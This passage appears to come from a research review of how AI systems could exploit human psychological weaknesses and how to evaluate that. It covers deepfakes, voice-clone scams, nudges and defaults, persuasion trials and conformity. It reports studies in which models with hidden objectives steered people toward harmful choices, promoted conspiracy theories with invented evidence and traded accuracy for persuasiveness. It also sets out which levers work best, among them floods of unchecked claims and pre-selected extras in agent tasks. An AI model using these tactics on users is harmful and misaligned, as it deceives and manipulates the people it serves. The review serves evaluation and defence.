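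A video can also change beliefs by serving as evidence, even when viewers know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, warned people that a video was fake and then immediately showed it to them. The video showed a local official admitting to a bribe. In two experiments, 53% and 47% of these viewers still judged him guilty because of what he said in the video, compared with 12% and 10% of people who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise. About half of the viewers who said they believed the warning still relied on the video. The official was fictional, though, so some participants may have been answering within the story, much as filmgoers call a character a murderer. A better test would measure the effect on a real person's reputation.

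Warnings can also discredit genuine evidence. When the researchers labelled a genuine recording as fake, the share of participants who judged the official guilty because of it fell from 90% to 66%. Someone caught on camera could exploit this by claiming the recording is fake.

Fake pictures can also alter what people remember having seen. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), people who saw AI-edited versions of earlier images reported an average of 3.8 false memories out of a possible 12, against 2.3 for people who saw the images unedited. The average was 4.6 when AI turned the edited images into videos. Both differences from the unedited group are large, at roughly 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations, and people were also more confident in their false memories. But this is one experiment with 2024 tools, and it tested memories of pictures, so it doesn't show that AI could plant a memory of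 a crime or a childhood event.

Convincing fakes score far higher than hidden signals. Exploitability is high when measured by what people believe, though nobody has a good estimate of how often they act on a fake. Persistence varies with the type of fake. Calling the real grandson ends the deception at once but does not recover the money. A fake confession can keep influencing people who know it is fake. Harm can be severe, as Arup's loss and the wider toll of impersonation scams show.

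Testing should start with propensity, which is easy to measure. Evaluators can ask a model to imitate a named private person's voice, or to script a call in which it pretends to be someone's manager, and count how often it agrees. The efficacy trial needs participants who agree in advance to receive a simulated scam at an unknown time in the following weeks. With the consent of a participant's relative or colleague, researchers would clone that person's voice and have an AI system call the participant to ask for something harmless, such as a dummy security code. They would randomly vary whether the voice is familiar, whether the caller claims authority and whether there is a deadline. Scammers impersonated relatives long before voice cloning, so another group would get the same request by text message, and researchers would attribute only the difference between the groups to the clone. The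 main result would be the share of people who hand over the code before checking who is asking for it.

When a fake video serves as evidence, researchers should tell participants that it was fake and ask for their judgement again a week later. A detection score can't show whether the video still affects what participants think of the person in it.

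## Judgement shortcuts and their replication record

Judgement shortcuts can steer people through the wording of a question, the option that applies if they do nothing or the first number they hear. None of this requires deception, whereas a cloned voice deceives the listener about who is speaking. Some of these effects are among the most reliable in psychology, but others did not appear when researchers repeated the experiments. A system that can only talk can use only some of the reliable ones.

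### Anchoring, framing and two failed primes

The Many Labs project is the best single test of several shortcuts. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues retested 13 published effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Every site used the same materials and the project reported every result, so publication bias could not inflate its averages.

Anchoring replicated best. People seem to start from the number they have just seen and adjust too little. In one question, participants estimated the population of Chicago after reading either that it was above 200,000 or that it was below 5 million. Across four such questions, the high and low anchors pushed estimates apart by about 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, more than in the original experiment (about 0.9).

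Part of that shift is sensible. The statement that Chicago has fewer than 5 million residents is true, and a person with no idea of the answer has good reason to use it. The questions were also about facts that few people know, and wrong answers carried no penalty. A tenant who has just looked at ten flats in the same street would probably be much harder to anchor when judging a rent.

Framing means describing the same outcomes in different words. The standard test describes an outbreak expected to kill 600 people and offers two programmes. One saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but most gamble when they are described as deaths. The usual explanation is that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, so people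 take risks to avoid them. Many Labs found an effect of d = 0.60, about half the original 1.13 but still substantial.

Two priming effects did not replicate at all. In priming, an incidental cue is supposed to change a later, unrelated judgement. Earlier experiments had found that seeing an American flag made people more conservative (d = 0.50) and seeing a picture of money made them more supportive of the existing social order (d = 0.80). Many Labs found effects of 0.03 and -0.02. Cues of this sort, like the faint image changes that nudge people towards "cat", don't belong in a persuasion evaluation.

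### Repetition, exposure and scarcity

People rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen or heard it before. The common explanation for this illusory truth effect is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) pooled the experiments and estimated the effect at d = 0.39 to 0.53, depending on the comparison. Later studies have replicated it, even among people who know the correct answer. Most of the increase in perceived truth comes from the second exposure, and heavy repetition can make people suspicious. The effect is weaker for wildly implausible statements and for strongly held political beliefs, which limits its use for changing votes.

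Mere exposure is the same idea applied to liking. People come to prefer shapes, faces or tunes because they have encountered them before. Bornstein's meta-analysis of 208 experiments (1989) found a correlation of about 0.26, or roughly d = 0.5. Montoya and colleagues (2017) reanalysed 268 exposure curves and found that liking peaks after 10 to 20 exposures and then declines. Anyone who uses an assistant every day passes 20 exposures within weeks, so mere exposure can't explain an attachment that keeps growing for months. Liking an assistant more also doesn't mean complying with its requests.

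Scarcity appeals rely on the rule of thumb that whatever is running out must be worth having, and deadlines also leave people less time to think. Barton and colleagues (2022) pooled 416 effects and found that scarcity modestly raises people's intention to buy. Real purchases are a stricter test than intentions. Browne and Jones (2017), in *What works in e-commerce*, analysed some 6,700 experiments on shopping websites and estimated that messages about low stock raised revenue per visitor by 2.9% and countdown timers by 1.5%. Gains of that size are useful to a shop with a million visitors, but they mean that very few of those visitors bought anything they would otherwise have left alone.

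### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Defaults work partly because people are reluctant to make an effort, and partly because many read the default as a recommendation. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, put the average effect of defaults at d = 0.62 and cite an earlier meta-analysis that found 0.68. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives a similar estimate of 0.58, but from only 14 effects, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00.

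The most famous example of a default effect is organ donation. In European countries that register people as donors unless they object, registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher than in countries where people have to sign up. The countries differ in other ways too, and the registered donors include people who never thought about the question. The comparison shows that a default can enrol very large numbers of people, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

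Defaults can also fail. *How effective is nudging? #2*, a blog post on the smallest effects in Mertens and colleagues' data, reports one default with an effect of d = 0.0002.

### Correcting the average nudge

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change to how choices are presented that forbids nothing and leaves financial incentives much the same. Reminders, simpler forms and calorie labels are others. Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43 (0.45 before they corrected the data). If that were the true average, many small changes in wording and layout would be powerful tools for an AI system. Other researchers soon argued that most of the reported effect was due to publication bias.

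An invented example shows how large that bias can be. Suppose a nudge does nothing, and researchers publish only results that are positive and statistically significant. With two groups of n people each, chance alone moves the measured effect by a typical amount, the standard error:

standard error of d ≈ √(2 / n)

The standard error is 0.20 with 50 people per group and 0.02 with 5,000. A result has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and when the true effect is zero, significant results average about 2.34 standard errors. If only significant results were published, a nudge that does nothing would appear to have an average effect of 0.47 in the small studies and 0.05 in the large ones.

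As a result, published effects are larger in smaller studies. In the nudge data, effects rose by 2.10 for every unit of standard error. By that slope, a study with 50 people per group would report an effect about 0.38 higher than one with 5,000. Small studies can also have larger effects for legitimate reasons, since researchers tend to test intensive, face-to-face nudges on fewer people. The slope alone can't separate the two explanations.

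*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) combines two kinds of correction for publication bias. The first estimates how likely a result is to be published from its statistical significance, then gives extra weight to published results of the kinds that are less likely to appear. If insignificant results have a one-in-ten chance of publication, each one that appears stands in for ten. The second fits a line relating the effects to their standard errors and extends it to a standard error of zero, which predicts what an infinitely large study would find. The method runs many versions of both and gives most weight to those that best predict the data.

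| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction | After correction, using only each study's most precise result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as labels and comparisons with neighbours | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults and the range of options | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders and commitments | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

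The paper's title slightly overstates these results. Maier and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For all nudges together, the hypotheses of no average effect and some average effect predicted the data about equally well. When the analysis used only the most precise results, the Bayes factor was about three to one in favour of some effect. The evidence against an effect was strong for information nudges, at 34 to 1, but inconclusive for structure nudges, where the corrected effect could be anywhere from 0.00 to 0.43.

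Other methods also produce a small average effect. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three of them to the same data and got -0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, came to a similar conclusion about behavioural measures against climate change. That paper shares an author with the one by Maier and colleagues, so it is not a fully independent check.

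### What an average near zero can hide

An average effect can be near zero because nothing works or because very different effects cancel out. *Meaningless Means #1* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2022), a post on the research blog Data Colada, shows how averaging can hide such differences, using the largest and smallest effects on food choice in the nudge data. In one study, cafeteria customers who got a 50% bigger portion of pasta ate more of it (d = 3.08). In the other, moving vegetarian dishes to a separate part of a menu made people less likely to choose them (d = -0.24), as the researchers had expected. The average of the two effects is 1.42, which is far from both results.

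They add that some nudges, such as making organ donation the default, clearly have large effects, so the average could be zero only if other nudges backfired just as strongly, which seems unlikely. Their objection is strongest against the corrected result for financial nudges, where Maier and colleagues found an average effect of zero and no sign that the effect varied between nudges. Taken literally, that result means preselecting a type of car insurance has no more effect than reminding borrowers of a promise to repay.

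The pasta example is less convincing. Barbara Rolls, who ran that study, told the bloggers that it involved no nudging. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also explains that the effect looks so large because many customers finished the dish and so had the same score, which inflates d. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect is about 0.8.

Replication Index makes a more technical criticism of the corrections. About 91% of the published effects are positive, but the models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. When they place the centre of that curve near zero, they imply that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. The published results would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired.

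The post then calculates that the nudges that work have an average effect of 0.26 under one model and 0.44 under the other. But if effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the positive half would still average 0.24, even though half of all nudges would backfire. The figures show how much nudges vary, which doesn't help a policymaker who can't tell in advance which ones will work.

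An AI system might gain a lot from nudges because it can try many versions on many users and keep whichever works. Suppose true effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A system that picked nudges at random would get an average effect of 0.04, while one that tried ten and could identify the best would get about 0.50. This is an upper estimate, since noise makes the best one hard to identify and, as Szaszi and colleagues note, publication bias may have produced much of the variation. Still, a system that learns from its users' reactions could achieve more than the average suggests.

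The evidence for defaults holds up better in this dispute than the evidence for other nudges. Szaszi and colleagues are sceptical of nudges but make an exception for defaults, and the structural category, which includes defaults, is the only one of the three whose effect could still be sizeable after correction. Nobody in this exchange published a corrected estimate for defaults alone, so the figure of 0.6 is uncorrected and probably too high.

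### Academic trials and government trials

Statistical corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided this problem by obtaining every trial from two American nudge units, teams that apply behavioural science to government services. The units typically sent people a letter or an email, such as one encouraging members of the armed forces to rejoin a savings plan. DellaVigna and Linos compared these trials with nudge trials published in academic journals.

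| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Typical number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average increase in the desired behaviour | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

The details of sample size come from an earlier version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), which also found strong signs of selective publication in the journals. In the academic sample, papers whose best result was just above the usual threshold for significance outnumbered those whose best result fell just short by more than four to one. The nudge units' results showed no such jump. DellaVigna and Linos concluded in the earlier version that publication bias could explain the entire gap between 8.7 and 1.4 points. In the published version, they attribute about 70% of the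 gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves.

Some of the gap may have causes other than bias. *Scaling Nudges*, an analysis of 123 trials, found smaller effects among people who were already unlikely to do what the nudge encouraged. Effects were also smaller when researchers measured behaviour broadly, because a narrow measure can count substitution as an increase. For example, someone vaccinated at the clinic that sent the reminder might otherwise have gone to a pharmacy.

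The 1.4-point figure is a better guide to the effect of short text messages than d = 0.43. It understates the effect of nudges as a whole, though, because the researchers left out the one trial that changed a default, and government rules largely prevented the units from running others. It is also an average for messages that mostly urged people to do something useful. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that nudges depend on whether people already wanted the option. If so, a nudge towards a bad investment should work less well than a nudge towards a pension. The review also reports that telling people about a nudge doesn't weaken it, so a disclosure notice may offer little protection.

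### An AI adviser with a hidden objective

None of these studies involved a conversation with an AI. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people each faced three imaginary decisions. Half had financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a fixed budget, and the rest had emotional ones, such as how to respond to criticism at work. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful trackers included one that might not exist and one with a low price but a costly subscription.

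Participants rated the four options, exchanged at least ten messages with an AI agent and rated the options again. All the agents ran on GPT-4o and had a summary of the participant's personality. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had a hidden instruction to steer participants toward one of the harmful options, with points for success. A third agent had the same instruction plus a list of established psychological tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

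The researchers counted a harmful shift when someone moved from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another:

| Decisions | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results; its abstract gives slightly higher financial figures for the first two agents. Manipulation raised harmful shifts by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision, but the list of tactics had no measurable additional effect. With 114 financial decisions in each manipulative group, a rough 95% interval for the effect of the tactics runs from a 14-point decrease in harmful shifts to an 11-point increase, so the study could have missed a modest increase.

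The manipulative agent that wasn't given the list also had tactics to draw on. Its instructions told it to reason about each user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before replying, and GPT-4o's training data surely included plenty about salesmanship. The trial shows that a written list adds little to what the model can already do, but it doesn't show that tactics are useless. The list may also have made the agent's manipulation easier to notice. Among people with financial decisions, 29% of those who talked to the agent with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who talked to the other manipulative agent, although this difference was within the range of chance.

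The effect of manipulation compared with no advice is also smaller than the 30-point gap. The neutral agent gave good advice, moving people towards the best option in 32% of financial decisions and 28% of emotional ones, so part of the gap comes from good advice that the other groups never received. The products were imaginary and nobody could lose money. Participants were also choosing for a fictional user, so they had less reason to resist than someone spending their own savings. The researchers didn't contact participants again, so the trial didn't measure whether the effects lasted.

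It also provides little evidence about individual shortcuts. The agent with tactics used false urgency or scarcity in only 3% of its financial replies and almost never in emotional conversations. It more often made the harmful option sound pleasant, in 30% of its financial replies and 46% of its emotional ones. The agent most likely succeeded simply because people asked an assistant for advice, the assistant gave bad advice, and most of them still found it helpful.

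### What a conversational AI can use

A chatbot can use framing, repetition and scarcity in any reply. It can describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, repeat a claim over several conversations, or say that an offer ends tonight. Conversation also suits step-by-step compliance techniques such as foot-in-the-door, which starts with a small request and follows it with a larger one.

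Anchoring also requires the chatbot to mention a number before the user has settled on one. Users often prompt this by asking what a used car is worth or what salary to request. The chatbot's number loses most of its influence if they have already compared prices. A negotiating assistant that works for the other side is more worrying, because making the first offer is part of its job.

Setting a default requires control over what happens when the user does nothing, which a chatbot that only talks doesn't have. It can list the option it is promoting first and call it the usual choice, but the user still has to act. An AI agent that fills in forms, books travel or prepares an order can leave a paid extra selected or choose a plan that renews automatically, and the user only has to approve the result. The evidence for defaults therefore applies much more directly to agents than to chatbots.

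Defaults also score highest on persistence, because an unwanted subscription keeps costing money until somebody notices it, whereas a frame influences one decision. The harm per person is usually small, but it can be large when the default concerns a pension or a loan. Mere exposure scores lowest on every criterion, since it happens even without any attempt to persuade and mainly produces a mild liking.

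Testing each verbal shortcut separately would be a poor use of money. If a shortcut raises the share of people who do something from 17.2% to 18.6%, the average gain in the government trials, a trial needs about 12,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The effect in Sabour and colleagues' trial was about twenty times as large, so a few hundred people would be enough. Evaluators would learn more by giving a model a hidden commercial objective, letting it choose its own methods and measuring what people buy with real money. The trial should include a group that gets no advice, so researchers can separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. Counting tactics in the transcripts can't replace measuring purchases, because manipulative cues do not reliably predict whether persuasion succeeds.

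Agents need a separate test of defaults, and most of it requires no human participants. Evaluators can give an agent a shopping or booking task and a hidden incentive to sell extras, then count how often it leaves an unrequested extra in the basket. A smaller trial with people would measure how many approve the order without removing the extra. Half the participants should see the extra and its price on a separate line, because the developer could add that safeguard immediately if it worked.

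## Belief in claims people cannot check

Someone who asks a chatbot about immigration policy or a new drug can rarely verify the answer before the conversation ends. A system can exploit this through conversation alone, whereas it needs control over a form or a checkout to exploit people's tendency to accept defaults. People also tend to believe a system more when it makes more factual claims.

### How volume becomes belief

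A persuasive model makes specific claims, such as figures, dates and the findings of named reports, faster than anyone can look them up. In the debating trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, so the AI made one roughly every 23 seconds, while the listener was also reading and typing replies.

Listeners therefore had to judge the case by how it looked, and they did this badly. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (r = 0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as closely to false claims as to true ones.

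People's beliefs changed more when persuaders seemed to offer more evidence. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest study of this question appeared in 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions, and estimated how much each change added to its effect:

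| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to provide facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than post-training did, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet the gap between them was larger than the 3.2-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among commercial models, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

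Researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Safeguards on only the largest commercial models therefore can't contain the risk.

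The instruction to provide facts worked better than seven alternatives, including a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Psychologists had recommended moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a style of conversation that campaigners use on doorsteps, but both did worse than the plain request. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Each additional claim was associated with an average of 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims, or information density, accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. However, the study randomised the instructions and the training but not the number of claims, so a more confident or better organised style could be responsible for some of the effect.

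Accuracy fell as the density of claims rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The newer version was also about 13 points less accurate than the older GPT-4o. Combining the most persuasive settings produced an estimated average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start, with 30% of the claims inaccurate.

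The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The researchers also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### The dispute over personalisation

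Much of the public worry about AI persuasion concerns microtargeting, which means tailoring a message to what the sender knows about each person. In the study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three versions of it. They gave models the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and used all this information to pick replies. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the 8.5-point effect without it.

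Matz, Teeny and colleagues seem to contradict this in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). They had ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 write advertisements and political appeals to suit people's personalities or moral values, then tested them on 1,788 people. The matching message did significantly better in 20 of 33 tests.

Most of the conflict comes from the teams measuring different things. Matz and colleagues mainly asked people how persuasive a message was, and someone can admire an advertisement without changing their mind. Their results weaken as the measure gets closer to behaviour. In a preregistered experiment where each person saw only one version, matching raised the ratings but didn't significantly change what people said they would pay for an iPhone or donate to a politician. In another, a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome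 raised the price people said they would pay by $117, but one for trainers had no significant effect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes.

The comparisons differed too. Most of Matz and colleagues' tests compared a matching message with one written for a different kind of person, so the matching message may have done better only because the other one put people off. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found signs of this in two studies of charity appeals. Wrongly personalised messages did worse than generic ones in both, while correctly personalised messages did better than generic ones in only one.

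The two camps have also argued about what information a model needs. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that GPT-4's political messages were no more persuasive when it tailored them to people's demographics. Teeny and Matz objected that age and party are poor substitutes for psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that richer data might help, but noted that demographics are what political campaigns actually have. The later study of 707 issues partly answers the objection, because its models saw people's own reasons for their views, but not their personality scores.

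A conversation allows much personalisation without a profile. If someone says they are worried about hospital waiting times, any competent model will talk about waiting times. That may be why a conversation moved opinion about 3 points more than a written message, while a profile added less than half a point. But the advantage of conversation isn't settled. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

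Personalisation may influence what people confide more than what they believe. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a model over five days. Personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information. But repeated contact did more than personalisation to make a model seem close, competent and useful.

### AI against human experts

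The debating trials were among four experiments that together included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the human persuaders every reasonable chance to succeed. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The "selected" members of the public were roughly the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants.

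| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader did reliably better than the AI's average. The debaters' results didn't improve significantly after coaching that included showing them what the AI would have written in their place.

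When the AI was limited to the debaters' length and speed, it and the coached debaters differed by 0.0 points (confidence interval about ±1.7). The limits cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their sense that it understood them fell by 7.

This is the best evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't show that the number of claims explains the whole effect. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of fewer than five. They still tied with an AI that made 12, so either each of their claims was more persuasive or they persuaded people in some other way. The limits also changed length and speed together, and a slower AI gives people more time to think of objections.

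In the last of the four experiments, which involved real money, participants chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p. However, a £1 windfall is a very small stake, and canvassers who usually fundraise in person may have been less effective by text.

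The AI in that test was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, but the researchers didn't compare this with any other strategy, so the result can't show that facts led people to donate. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are a reason for caution. The more people felt they had learned, the more their support for a petition rose (r = 0.87 across conditions), but learning had no reliable link to signing (r = -0.15). Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Facts seem to help win over opponents but matter less for getting supporters to act.

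### Voters in three countries

Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion on voters during election campaigns in 2024 and 2025, and Vargiu and Nai (2025) summarise the results in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. By comparison, political advertising probably shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

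Effects were larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. The researchers recruited about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American. Opposition supporters there moved by up to 10 points, while Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris (Free Malaysia Today, *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). David Rand, a senior author of the research, told reporters that about one participant in 10 in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a changed voting intention (News Central TV, *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*); nobody checked how participants voted.

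The American effect was probably smaller partly because most voters already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris. When the researchers tried the same approach on a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double figures. In the debating trials, the AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among listeners who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4).

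Of the 27 rhetorical strategies that the models used, supplying factual information was again among the strongest predictors of success. Although the models were told to stay factual, those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The AI also shifted participants' views even though, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, they knew it would try to persuade them. Such a warning may reduce the effect, but it doesn't remove it.

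### False conclusions and how to correct them

Political issues usually have true facts on both sides. Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because most of them are false. The four experiments by Costello and colleagues involved 3,996 Americans, and in the last of them the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence and told them to promote a theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
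|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | -14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was told to promote. Among the other three models, Claude told the fewest falsehoods and had the largest effect, so lying more did not make a model more persuasive.

Falsehoods sometimes help a persuader. An instruction to argue truthfully cut GPT-4o's effect by more than half, whereas in the study of 707 issues, permission to fabricate did not make Llama more persuasive. The subject probably explains the difference. A model arguing for a higher minimum wage can find plenty of true facts, but one arguing that the moon landing was fake soon runs out. A rule to tell the truth therefore restricts a persuader most when its conclusion is false, as a safeguard should.

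Corrections also reduced belief. After GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed, had promoted a theory, an AI told participants in a second conversation that the first had misled them, and rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. By contrast, a fake confession video still influenced about half the viewers who had received a warning, perhaps because a warning alone doesn't rebut the evidence. But Costello and colleagues corrected people minutes after misleading them, and outside an experiment nobody knows which conversations need correcting.

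People were also more careful about what they would say in public. Talking to a model that argued against the theory cut the share of participants willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while talking to one that promoted it raised that share by at most 9 points. This caution should limit how far a false belief spreads, although the posts were hypothetical.

Trust in AI was the strongest predictor of who changed their mind. Each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with an additional 5.4-point shift toward whichever side the model's output supported. Frequent AI users shifted less, and political identity made no reliable difference.

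### Whether this is a weakness at all

One could object that people who change their minds after hearing evidence are doing exactly what they should. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, gives the odds that a conclusion is true after hearing some claims:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing these claims if the conclusion is true / chance of hearing them if it is false)

Suppose each claim is 1.2 times as likely to appear if the conclusion is true as if it is false. Twelve independent claims then multiply the odds that the conclusion is true by about 9, and 37 multiply them by about 850. A listener who became almost certain after 37 such claims would be reasoning correctly.

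If the speaker would have found 37 claims for either side, the two chances are equal, the fraction is 1, and the listener's belief should not change. Models can argue either side almost equally well. GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories about as easily as it lowered it. Real listeners move only roughly 0.3 points per claim, but they move about as much for false claims as for true ones. As Costello and colleagues write, people "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation".

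The problem is therefore that the claims go unchecked, not that people update their beliefs in response to them. Teaching people to distrust long factual answers would protect them from bad persuaders but also keep them from learning from good ones. Courts address this problem by giving each side an advocate who can expose the other's errors, but a private chat has no opposing advocate to challenge the model's claims.

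Believing claims one cannot check still counts as a weakness for evaluation, even when it is rational. Exploitability is high for opinions and less certain for actions. Persistence is moderate, with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remaining after a month in the study of 707 issues. Harm depends almost entirely on the subject. A mistaken view of a cancer treatment could kill the person who holds it, while one about a ballot measure does them very little harm. None of these trials tested beliefs with life-or-death stakes.

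### Testing claims and the ability to check them

The cheapest useful test needs no human participants. Evaluators can ask a model to argue for false conclusions about medicine, money and politics, then record how often it complies and how many of its claims are false. The gap between GPT-5.2 and the other three models shows how much results can differ. Evaluators should also judge whether the evidence as a whole supports the conclusion, because a model can mislead with true facts.

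A trial with people should measure whether they can tell a good case from a bad one. The same model would argue for the right answer with some participants and the wrong answer with others, on questions where a mistake costs them real money. Half of each group would also see a second model's checks on each claim as it appears. If the checks make people harder to mislead without making them harder to inform, they are a safeguard worth building. Another group could talk to a model that makes fewer claims in replies of the same length and speed. This would separate the effect of the number of claims from the effects of length and speed, which the debating trials could not do.

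Evaluations can test personalisation later because its effect is so small that detecting it would take a very large sample. If opinions after a conversation have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for people's starting opinions, detecting the 0.43-point effect of personalisation would take about 19,000 people per group. Detecting a 4.2-point effect, which is how much the AI's persuasive effect fell when researchers limited the length and speed of its replies, would take about 200.

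## Conformity, obedience and deference to AI advice

People sometimes follow others without hearing any evidence. They may go along with a majority, obey someone in charge or adopt an adviser's choice because checking it would take too long. Psychologists have studied conformity and obedience since the 1950s, and both effects replicate well, but most experiments used human groups and authorities. Deference to advice probably transfers to AI more easily, since AI assistants routinely give advice.

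### Conformity and obedience among people

In Solomon Asch's experiments, a participant sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the rest of the group worked for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with it on about a third of those trials. Bond's 2005 meta-analysis of 125 such experiments found an average effect of d = 0.89. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2023 and again found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid people for correct answers.

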